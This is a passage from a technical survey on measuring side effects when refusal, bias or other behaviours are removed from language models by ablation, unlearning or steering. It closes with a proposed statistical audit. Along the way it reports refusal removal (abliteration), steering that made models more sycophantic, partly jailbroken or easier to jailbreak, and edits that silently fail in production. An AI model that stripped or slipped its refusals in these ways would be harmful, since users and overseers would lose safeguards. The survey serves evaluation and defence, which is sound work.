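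The damage was mild. The hypotheses that passed had an average AUC of 0.59, so the judge would order a random pair of answers correctly 59% of the time. The result also depended on the prompt bank. A tester who had asked only about personality and values would have reported no side effects.

The program also found changes that a fixed test had missed. The researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, and some of the new answers were places such as Tirana, the capital of Albania. On the standard yes-or-no version of Persona, the edited model's agreement with the statements changed by only about 0.015 on average, but 41 of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed. The edited model brought up Albanian and Soviet politics when the topic was unrelated, turned questions into psychological questionnaires, and was more willing to justify harm.

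The choice of judge matters most when the changes are small. The table shows how many of 200 hypotheses passed with each of three judges. The first row is for a model whose behaviour changed a great deal after it was retrained on a stronger model's reasoning.

| Change to the model | Qwen3 as judge | Gemini as judge | GPT-5-nano as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on a stronger model's reasoning | 158 | 160 | 134 |
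| Editing ten facts | 88 | 42 | 50 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 10 | 1 | 2 |

With either of the other judges, nearly all the evidence of damage from unlearning disappears. The damage found with the first judge may still be real. A judge that isn't told which model wrote an answer can't tell two identical models apart except by luck, so a weak judge is more likely to miss a real difference than to report a false one.

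A finding is more reliable as evidence that behaviour changed than as a description of the change. A hypothesis with several clauses can pass because one of them is accurate, and the program doesn't test the final summary. For the unlearned model, the summary lists offensive and threatening content as a theme based on one hypothesis about a single quotation.

Rare failures are almost invisible to this method. Suppose a removal makes a model threaten the user in 2% of its answers and changes nothing else. Even a perfect judge could tell the models apart only on those answers, so the AUC would be 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. With $N$ judgments per hypothesis, the smallest AUC that counts as significant is roughly

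$$0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $z$ is about 3.4 if only one of 135 hypotheses is true. The researchers used 400 judgments for the unlearned model, which gives a threshold of about 0.60. Detecting an AUC of 0.51 would take almost 40,000.

### Side effects on a task without refusals

A removal can also change a model's judgment on tasks unrelated to the target. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested this by comparing Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion) with publicly released versions from which a third party had removed refusal.

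The models had to predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the following week. Both versions received the same briefings. Each model made 5,400 decisions (60 companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision), for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two versions would show a different inclination rather than greater skill.

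| Change after refusal was removed | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of predictions that a price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the argument against its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of that argument | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Fafuła had registered three predictions before collecting the data. The first, that the edited models would be more optimistic, held in both families and in both falling and rising markets. The second, that they would give fewer answers with very low confidence, failed because hardly any model gave such answers. The third was that they would express less doubt. The table supports it, but Fafuła chose which words to count as doubt only after the run, and including words such as "although" reverses the result for Gemma.

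Both changes in confidence are statistically clear, but Gemma's average fell only slightly, while Qwen's rose by a tenth of the scale. Fafuła argues that if removing refusal simply made models speak more freely, confidence should have risen in both. A developer could not have predicted Qwen's change from Gemma's.

The edited Gemma's extra optimism would have looked like an improvement in choosing shares to anyone who tested both versions only in a rising market. Warsaw's main index rose by 15.4% over the period. Among the largest companies, following the edited model's predictions would have earned 0.57% in rising weeks, while following the original's would have lost 0.04%. In falling weeks, the edited model's predictions would have led to a loss of 0.61%, and the original's to a gain of 0.05%.

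The study doesn't include a model with an equally large random edit, so it can't show whether the optimism comes from losing refusal or from being edited at all. It also covers only one task, in Polish, and edits by one third party.

### A false finding from a mismatched comparison

When Fafuła used the weights exactly as published, the Gemma edited to remove refusal gave a confidence of 0.6 or less in 30% of its answers, compared with 16% for the original. An earlier pilot had suggested that removing refusal also removed a model's doubt, because low-confidence answers disappeared, but it compared quantised versions of the two models made with different software. The pilot models were also much less consistent, with five attempts at the same decision disagreeing in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the later study.

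The main study nearly went wrong in a similar way. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that arranges instructions and questions into the text a model receives. The template put stray brackets and symbols into the instructions, so the two versions received different prompts. Fafuła found the error by checking the exact text and number of tokens each version received, then threw out the edited model's 5,400 decisions and collected them again.

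More data or a stricter significance test would not have caught either error, because the two set-ups really did behave differently, but for reasons other than the removal. Pope and colleagues' program would have the same weakness, since its judge can detect that two sets of answers differ but not why.

### Which behaviours move together under steering

Steering strengthens or weakens a behaviour by adding a direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Researchers have measured the side effects of steering on an unusually wide range of behaviours, so it provides useful evidence. However, unlike removal, steering leaves every component in place and lets the operator choose its strength, so the size of its side effects is a poor guide to the size of those from pruning or ablation.

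Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models of 2 to 8 billion weights to refuse less, make fewer false statements, or show less social bias, then tested them on 18 datasets. Two of their five methods delete the part of the stream along a direction instead of adding to it, so the results for those two apply most directly to removal.

They summarise the side effects as "entanglement", which is calculated from the change on each of the $n$ tests outside the target:

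$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d^{\text{original}}\right)^2}$$

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one test score rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and two stay the same, the average change is zero, but $E$ is 7.1 points. Improvements also raise $E$, so a high value isn't always bad.

Social behaviour was the most fragile, with some scores worsening by up to 76%. This category included sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, posing as human and trying to keep the user talking. Reducing refusal often made models more sycophantic. It also lowered scores on moral judgment by up to 26%, an effect that was severe in Llama but negligible in Qwen. Reducing false statements moved political views by as much as 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. Side effects also depended on the method. In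 Llama, two ways of reducing unsupported claims had opposite effects on whether the model contradicted a text it had been given.

Scores for reasoning changed by less than 2%, but this is weak evidence that reasoning was unharmed. The models had to answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens, and the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice. When researchers removed whole layers, the worst losses were in written mathematics and function calling, which these tests don't cover. The figures for social behaviour are also rough, because each comes from about 110 prompts and a model judge that agreed only moderately with people.

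Two precautions reduced the side effects. The first was to reject any edit that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled when the target was refusal or false statements. The second was to steer only when a detector flagged the prompt as similar to the target. This worked well for refusal but not for bias, where the detector flagged too many prompts. Even with a detector, one attempt to reduce false statements left Llama more biased and partly jailbroken.

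### Forecasting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built a much larger table of side effects. They steered three models of 4 to 12 billion weights towards and away from about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effect on 67 behaviours, ranging from asking clarifying questions to detecting harmful intent. A language model scored most of these on a scale from 1 to 4.

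Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours were linked, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, which suggests that the side effects depend on which direction is used.

Many of these effects were versions of the same change. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table. It ranged from short, punchy answers to answers in which models took more initiative, gave more examples and built up explanations step by step. A tester who finds 20 changed behaviours may therefore have counted one change, such as fuller answers, 20 times. Safety behaviours followed this pattern less closely in the two Gemma models than in Qwen.

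Some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite ways. Steering the smaller Gemma model to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. This happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour affected the other. The overlap between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best of several corrections. A small overlap with the refusal direction did not indicate that steering would leave refusal intact.

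To do better, the researchers tried to predict how a push at one layer would look a few layers later. For a steered behaviour *i* and another behaviour *j*, the forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction added to the stream, $W$ is a matrix that predicts the later layer's stream from the earlier one's, and $r_j$ is a probe that recognises behaviour *j* at the later layer. Both $W$ and the probes come from ordinary text, so the forecast doesn't require steering the model.

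For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction of the change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. However, the simple overlap between directions was right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the forecast's advantage over it was within the margin of error.

The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking the effects on different behaviours. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for overlap. This is still far below the maximum of 0.79 to 0.91 that the researchers estimate is possible given measurement noise. The top tenth of its predictions contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects. Knowing which behaviours tend to change no matter what the researchers steer was a better way to find those.

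These results depend on how reliably the language model scored the answers. A second model ranked them almost exactly as the first did, but a human rater's rankings met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four of 15 behaviours.

The general patterns are more likely than the specific numbers to apply to removal. Side effects differed between models of similar size under steering, just as they did under pruning and unlearning. Overlap failed as a warning sign, which also matters for removal because overlap doesn't measure what later layers do with the altered stream.

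### Coverage, false alarms and cost

| Search | What it covers | Protection against false alarms | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pope and colleagues | Any difference a model can describe, on the chosen prompts | Blinded tests and a 5% limit on the expected share of false findings | About $18 for 200 hypotheses, plus tens of thousands of answers |
| Fafuła | One task in depth | Predictions registered in advance and a check that both models read the same text | 21,600 decisions, plus 5,400 discarded |
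| Siu and colleagues | 18 fixed datasets | Checks of some model judges against people | About 8,200 test questions per edited model |
| Ong and colleagues | 67 fixed behaviours | A 5% limit on the expected share of false findings, and random directions | About 128,000 answers per model |

Only the automated comparison can detect a change that nobody had listed beforehand. The two steering studies used broad but fixed tests, and neither measured optimism about share prices. Fafuła's task did, and its 5,400 decisions per model were enough to detect small shifts, but it would not have revealed a loss of mathematical ability or a new tendency to leave blanks.

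Of these searches, the automated comparison and the 67-behaviour table are the best protected against chance findings, which they need to be because they test so many possibilities. They have no special protection against a mismatched comparison, where the two models differ in template or quantisation. Checking that both match takes almost no effort compared with running any of these searches.

The 67-behaviour table took so much work because the researchers steered so many behaviours. Each one took about 1,920 answers and, judging by the computing time they report, roughly three hours on a graphics processor, including scoring. Their forecasting method needs between 1,288 and 2,039 scored answers to set up. A developer checking only one fix could therefore measure its effects directly with about the same effort as forecasting them, and get far more accurate results. Forecasts make more sense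 for someone choosing among dozens of possible edits.

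## What a minimal side-effect audit should cover

A developer checking one removal fix can run a short audit rather than measure 67 behaviours. The audit would check about ten places where experiments so far suggest that damage tends to go unnoticed. The version described here is based on those experiments and is not an established standard. It is minimal because each item would catch a kind of failure that researchers have already seen and that the other items could miss.

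### A record of the edit

An audit applies to one exact edit, so the developer should first write down which components it removes, what replaces their outputs, and when it is active. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reading and changing a model's internal states while it runs, and the tool's configuration file is a good template for this record. The file names the model and lists attention heads by layer and head number. For steering, it gives the method, the strength, the layers and the vector's location. Individual requests can override the steering settings, so the record should also state who may do so.

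Layer numbers are easy to mix up. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) counts layers from 1, while much software counts from 0, so "layer 16" can mean two different layers.

The record should also include the prompt template, the quantisation, the sampling settings and the scoring program. Fafuła had to discard 5,400 decisions because of a template. A change in scoring can also affect the results more than the edit does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer.

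### Three comparisons

The audit should mainly compare the edited model with the unedited one, on the same questions and with the same settings. If the models sample their answers at random, the developer should also run the unedited model twice and count the questions on which the two runs differ, to see how many answers flip without an edit.

The second comparison removes the same amount of the model at random, repeated about five times because results vary a lot between random selections. This helps explain any damage the fix causes, but a fix that causes unacceptable damage fails the audit whatever the explanation. The random versions therefore need only the target test and any test that the fix fails.

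The third comparison is with a fix that removes nothing, such as an instruction in the prompt. In the tests by Si and colleagues, a long safety instruction caused more over-refusal than their best pruning, but the pruning could easily have caused more. If a removal shortens image descriptions, the audit could compare it with an instruction to write less.

### The behaviours to test

**Target behaviour in new contexts.** The developer should test the target behaviour in kinds of context that were not used to choose which components to remove. When Ma and colleagues removed attention heads, for example, racial bias hardly fell on kinds of question they had not used to choose the heads. Orgad and colleagues provide a good model for this test. They chose which weights to prune using one category of harm, such as malware, and tested on another, such as privacy violations. They excluded requests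 that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one category still reduced harmful answers in the others, which is much stronger evidence than a reduction on new malware requests would have been.

An audit should also prompt the model the way its users will. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) describes a Llama 2 model steered to accept changes to its own programming. Given two options, the model authorised a change to a more formal tone, but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. In another case, the model's two most likely next words expressed opposite preferences and each had a probability of about 0.39. A tester who sampled one answer could have reported either result, so an audit should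 sample several answers per prompt or check the probabilities.

The audit should cover **related harmless material**, meaning requests that share the target's topic or form but call for a different response. For a fix aimed at harmful answers, it should include harmless questions about finance and medicine, because B-TAP made Llama refuse most of the harmless financial ones. For a fix aimed at sycophancy, it should include questions on which the user is right.

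The audit should include tasks where the model has to write out its answer. Removing layers can eliminate function calling and mathematics while multiple-choice scores still look good, and Dhoka and colleagues recommend checking those two abilities first. The audit should also cover code and instruction following, with a separate score for each skill, because an average can hide the loss of one. Multiple-choice tests are still useful for measuring knowledge if the developer corrects the scores for guessing.

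**Calibration.** Removing attention layers made some models' calibration much worse while accuracy barely changed, so the developer should report ECE together with average confidence.

**Refusal, over-refusal and jailbreaks.** The share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered need separate limits, because their average can stay the same while both change. The developer should also use more than one safety test. Tang and colleagues steered models while fine-tuning them on examples of sycophancy or hallucination. With the largest dose of sycophancy steering, the success rate of harmful requests to the 14-billion-weight Qwen model stayed at 48% on HarmBench. Its StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, which is an improvement, but the share of unsafe XSTest requests it answered rose from 42% to 59%. When they steered against hallucination, the HarmBench rate fell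 by 39 to 85 points, while MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests. Each figure comes from a single run, and steering is not removal, but it would be rash to rely on one safety score or to infer safety from MMLU.

An audit should test jailbreaks separately from ordinary harmful requests, because a model can still refuse those requests after it has become easier to jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model for a harmless purpose, such as writing in a structured format, can make jailbreaks more likely to succeed. The study used both direct requests and attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and an audit should do the same.

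**Open-ended answers.** The last test is for changes that nobody thought to list. It can use the automated comparison by Pope and colleagues, or people can compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each difference then needs a test on new prompts. Total variation, the measure that Felicio favours, is an easy first check but cannot replace the other tests.

### Extra checks for edits made while the model runs

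An inference-time edit can fail because it is not running. Researchers usually make such edits with hooks, pieces of Python code that run whenever a chosen part of the model produces its output. To save time, a server may record the operations on its graphics chip and replay them. Khatri (2026) warns in *Undercurrent* that this replay bypasses Python hooks in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. An ablation that works in a research notebook could therefore silently do nothing in production. The tool by Ko and colleagues avoids this by building its edits into the recording.

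A hook can also act on the wrong vector. In vLLM's Llama-type models, each layer returns two vectors whose sum is the residual stream, and the first is only the output of the feed-forward block. Khatri checks for this mistake by running the same small model in two programs and requiring the residual stream vectors to agree within 0.1%. Taking the wrong vector would produce an error roughly a thousand times larger. A developer can run a similar check with the edit switched on, comparing the deployed model with the research copy. Switching the edit off should restore the original model's outputs.

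**Caching.** Servers store the keys and values that attention computes for each token of a prompt so they can reuse them when the same text appears again. If the edit changes these values, the server could run the edited model on values stored from the unedited one. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* that this can happen after a change of weights. They replaced a model that labelled reviews with one trained to apply the opposite labels, under the same name. The server reused the old model's stored values for about 92% of prompts. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points in a model with 0.5 billion weights and by 1.4 points, within the margin of error, in one with 32 billion.

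A removal fix will probably change the stored values less than retraining with opposite labels did. But the mistake is easy to prevent by emptying the shared cache or giving the edited model its own section of it. The developer should repeat the check just after restarting a server, when the server has no stored values of its own and takes them all from the shared cache.

**Detector errors.** Some edits act only when a detector fires. Suppose 1% of messages involve the target behaviour, and the detector catches 90% of them but also fires on 5% of ordinary messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it fires correctly on 90 and wrongly on 495, so about 85% of the edits affect messages that did not need one. The developer has to measure both how often the detector fires on ordinary text and what the edit does when it fires there. The developer can measure the second simply by forcing the edit on for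 harmless prompts. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) triggered an edit at random wrong moments and found that answers got gradually worse as the false triggers became more frequent.

The detector needs testing on the kind of text users send. Khatri cautions that detectors can degrade when the model version, prompt template or subject changes. An edit may also make its own detector less accurate if the detector reads a part of the model that the edit changes.

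**The audit should include long conversations.** A detector that fires wrongly on 2% of messages has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a conversation of 30 messages. If the edit switches on halfway through, the model continues from stored values that it computed without the edit. Most tests use short prompts and would miss any resulting problem. Siu and colleagues found minimal side effects in a separate test of reasoning over long texts, but they tested steering, and one long text is different from many turns of conversation.

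### Why finding no difference is not enough

Developers often report that a change made no significant difference, but this may only mean that their test was too small. Suppose that, on a test of 100 questions, a fix makes seven answers newly wrong and three newly right, so accuracy falls by four points. The drop is not significant by McNemar's exact test, the usual one for paired answers (*p* = 0.34). But the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about one, so these results can't distinguish a harmless fix from a bad one.

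Most published comparisons are inconclusive. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. In about 71% of them, the data neither showed a significant difference nor established that the two scores were within two points. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first declares a margin *m*, which is the largest acceptable loss, and the fix passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. With $b$ answers newly wrong and $c$ newly right out of $n$, the fix passes if

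$$\frac{c-b}{n} - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -m, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

SE is the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary between sets of questions. With the factor 1.645, a fix that really loses *m* points has at most a 5% chance of passing.

To plan the test, suppose the fix truly leaves accuracy unchanged. The standard error is then about $\sqrt{f/n}$, where *f* is the flip rate. For such a fix to have an 80% chance of passing, the margin must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

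$$n = \frac{2.487^2 f}{m^2} \approx \frac{6.18\,f}{m^2}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, an audit needs 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,545 questions for a two-point margin and about 247 for a five-point margin.

| Flip rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3,090 | 773 | 343 | 124 |
| 10% | 6,180 | 1,545 | 687 | 247 |
| 20% | 12,360 | 3,090 | 1,373 | 494 |

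The numbers in the table are minimums. If the fix lowers the score by one point, a two-point margin leaves one point to spare, so with 10% flips the developer needs 6,180 questions instead of 1,545. Singh uses the same formula to test whether two models are equivalent, which also means ruling out a large gain. For that test, the formula gives about a 60% chance of success, and raising that to 80% requires replacing 6.18 with 8.56. A developer looking for damage needs only the one-sided version.

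The flip rate varies between tests and has little to do with their difficulty. Singh found a median of 4.8% on GPQA (a set of very difficult science questions), 7.7% on GSM8K and 14.0% on MMLU. With a two-point margin, an audit would need 749, 1,184 and 2,164 questions respectively. In a quarter of the GSM8K comparisons, the flip rate was at least 19.8%. An audit would need 3,068 questions at that rate, but GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so even the whole test can't support a margin smaller than about three points.

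Singh's figures come from quantised models, and removing parts of a model may flip more answers, so it is safer to estimate the flip rate with a pilot. If 20 of 200 pilot questions flip, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, and the developer should plan for about 2,300 questions with a two-point margin.

The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they can choose one that the fix will pass. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of three points on 542 programming tasks and states that it chose the margin after seeing the data. Two of its comparisons had adjusted *p*-values of 0.051, so a slightly wider margin would have changed the verdict. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance.

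### Rare failures

Some failures are too serious to allow a margin of two points. If a model threatens users in 1% of its answers, a service that gives a million answers a day will produce 10,000 threats a day. A developer who reads 300 answers and finds no threats still can't rule out a rate of almost 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when *p* is 0.00994.

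An audit that finds no failures in *n* trials rules out only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. It takes 3,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above 0.1% and 30,000 to rule out a rate above 0.01%. The prompts also have to resemble real use, because an auditor can learn little about how a model treats a distressed user from 3,000 geography questions.

### Many tests and imperfect judges

If a fix has to pass every test, the developer doesn't need a stricter threshold for each one, because a fix that does unacceptable damage on any test still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But a harmless fix with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80%, the developer needs to replace 6.18 in the formula with about 13.4, which slightly more than doubles the number of questions.

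Trying many fixes makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass the audit by chance. If a developer tests 20 harmful versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can use one set of questions to choose between versions, but the final audit needs questions that weren't used to make that choice.

A broad search for any difference also needs a correction for multiple tests. Dhoka and colleagues used Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false finding. With *M* tests, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/*M*, the next with 0.05/(*M* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a search whose findings will get a second test.

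Scoring errors tend to hide damage. Suppose a program recognises 88% of refusals and wrongly counts 5% of answers as refusals. If the true refusal rate falls from 90% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 79.7% to 71.4%, a drop of 8.3 points instead of 10. If the error rates are the same for both models, every difference shrinks by a factor of 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83. The developer can correct for this by dividing the measured difference and its standard error by 0.83.

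Scoring errors do more harm if they differ between the two models, as they might if the edited model apologises before answering or writes gibberish. A person should therefore label a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. In the sample that Dhoka and colleagues labelled, their program flagged 88% of the refusals, and 94% of the responses it flagged were refusals.

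### The audit in a table

The sizes below assume 10% of answers flip. The first number is for a five-point margin, and the one in brackets is for a two-point margin. The developer should set all sizes and margins in advance and not keep adding questions until the fix passes.

| Check | Compare with | Size | When to stop or reject the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit active in the deployed system | Research copy, and the edit switched off | 20 prompts, repeated after a restart | Stop if the deployed and research copies disagree |
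| Early check of tool calls and mathematics | Unedited model | 50 of each | Stop if either score collapses |
| Target in at least three new contexts | Unedited model, random removals, prompt | 250 | Reject if no better than random removals; reconsider if no better than the prompt |
| Related harmless requests | Unedited model, prompt | 250 (1,550) | Reject unless the data rule out a loss as large as the margin |
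| Mathematics, code, tool calls and instructions | Unedited model, prompt | 250 (1,550) for each | Same rule for each skill |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Unedited model, prompt | 1,000 (1,550) | Same rule, after correcting for guessing |
| Calibration | Unedited model | The same multiple-choice answers | Reject if ECE may have risen by more than a limit set in advance |
| Harmful requests refused, harmless requests answered | Unedited model, prompt | 250 (1,550) of each | Same rule as for skills, applied to each rate |
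| Resistance to jailbreaks | Unedited model, prompt | 250 (1,550) attempts | Same rule as for skills |
| Open-ended answers | Unedited model | About 400 judgments for each suspected difference | Write a specific test for every confirmed difference |
| Severe failures | None needed | 300 (3,000) answers | Reject after one confirmed failure |

There is no simple formula for how many questions an ECE test needs. The developer can instead resample the questions a few thousand times, recompute the change in ECE each time, and use the 95th percentile of the results as the largest plausible rise.

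### An invented example

Suppose a model with 8 billion weights accepts users' mistaken opinions too often. Its developer uses science and history questions to find six attention heads that carry the user's suggestion, then sets their outputs to zero.

The developer tests the target behavior on 600 medical and legal questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The unedited model accepts 48% of the suggestions and the edited model accepts 21%, so the fix works in new contexts. Five removals of random heads give an average acceptance rate of 47%, so the improvement comes from the specific heads the edit removes. The edit also works better than an instruction to judge the evidence independently, which lowers the rate to 29%.

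The other results are less encouraging. "Worse" counts the questions on which only the unedited model did the right thing, and "better" counts those on which only the edited model did. Margins and losses are in percentage points.

| Test | Questions | Margin | Unedited | Edited | Worse | Better | Largest loss not ruled out | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the user is right | 800 | 3 | 91.0% | 86.0% | 60 | 20 | 6.8 | Failed |
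| Multiple-choice knowledge | 1,600 | 2 | 68.0% | 67.8% | 70 | 66 | 1.4 | Passed |
| Mathematics | 1,300 | 2 | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70 | 52 | 2.8 | Failed |
| Tool calls | 500 | 3 | 84.0% | 83.8% | 9 | 8 | 1.6 | Passed |
| Harmful requests refused | 450 | 3 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 11 | 8 | 2.3 | Passed |
| Harmless requests answered | 450 | 3 | 96.0% | 96.2% | 6 | 7 | 1.1 | Passed |
| Jailbreaks resisted | 400 | 3 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 15 | 12 | 2.9 | Passed |

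In the first row, the edited model ignores users' good suggestions as well as bad ones, because the removed heads carry both. Accuracy on these questions stays at 90.6% with random removals and 90.1% with the prompt, so the damage comes from removing these particular heads.

The mathematics result is inconclusive. The true loss could be as large as 2.8 points, so the fix has not met its margin, although an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.12) and many reports would stop there. Widening the margin now would defeat its purpose. The developer could plan a second test with new problems, but would need about 5,800 of them if the true loss is one point.

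The developer has little reason to pay for it while the first problem remains. The prompt removes less of the sycophancy but does far less harm when users are right, so it may be the better fix. The developer could also remove fewer heads and run the audit again on new questions.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit result applies only to the version tested. The developer should repeat the whole audit after quantisation, because rounding can undo an edit or make its side effects worse. After fine-tuning, the target test matters most, because ordinary fine-tuning has restored most of the hazardous knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. Fine-tuning can also make the model refuse more or less often.

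When a second edit is added, the audit should test it together with the first, because edits that pass separately can still fail in combination. If operators can switch edits on and off individually, the audit should test every combination they can select. Three switches give eight combinations, so there is good reason to limit which ones operators can select.

Repeating the search for components to remove can also produce a new edit, because the search can pick different components, as it did for Cavus and colleagues. Singh saw a similar effect in quantisation. In five of eight comparisons between two methods, changing only the random sample of text used to prepare the compressed models reversed which method scored higher.

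Official guidance provides some support for repeated testing. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk should "continuously assess and mitigate" those risks over the model's whole life, including development after release. This principle covers later changes to a model but does not prescribe particular tests for them. The code is voluntary. Its chairs describe it as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website.

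California's *SB 53*, which the governor approved in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A fix that zeroes a few heads might not count as a substantial modification. Even if it did, the duty to publish would not require the developer to check whether the ablation had damaged the model's mathematical ability or made it ignore users who are right.

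### Cost and completeness

One objection is that the audit is too expensive for a small fix. With five-point margins, it takes about 3,300 scored answers for each version of the model, or about five hours on one graphics processor at the speed of the 67-behaviour study. With two-point margins, it takes about 14,000 answers, or 22 hours. These times exclude the random removals and the open-ended comparison. People also have to write the related harmless questions and label samples of answers, which may cost more than the computing.

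Running the smallest tests first saves work on bad fixes. Fifty tool calls are enough to detect the kind of collapse that followed the removal of whole layers, so most of the larger tests are necessary only for fixes that pass the smaller ones. Testing both models on the same questions also reduces the number of questions needed. For MMLU with a two-point margin, Singh calculates that 2,164 questions are enough if both models answer the same ones, compared with 7,727 if they answer separate sets. Someone releasing a small model for hobbyists could reasonably use five-point margins and state that smaller losses remain possible. A hospital would need tighter margins and questions about its own work.

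The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that no list of tests is complete, and a developer who has passed an audit may stop looking for side effects. The open-ended comparison reduces this risk, but it rarely detects small changes or failures confined to a few prompts. Developers may also learn to make fixes that pass the listed tests while doing damage elsewhere, particularly if they reuse the same questions.

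For both reasons, an audit can support only a limited claim, such as that the fix lowered scores by at most two points on each of these skills, on questions like these, in this version of the model. To catch rarer failures, the developer has to keep checking samples of real conversations after release. An inference-time edit is useful here because the operator can switch it off as soon as a problem appears.
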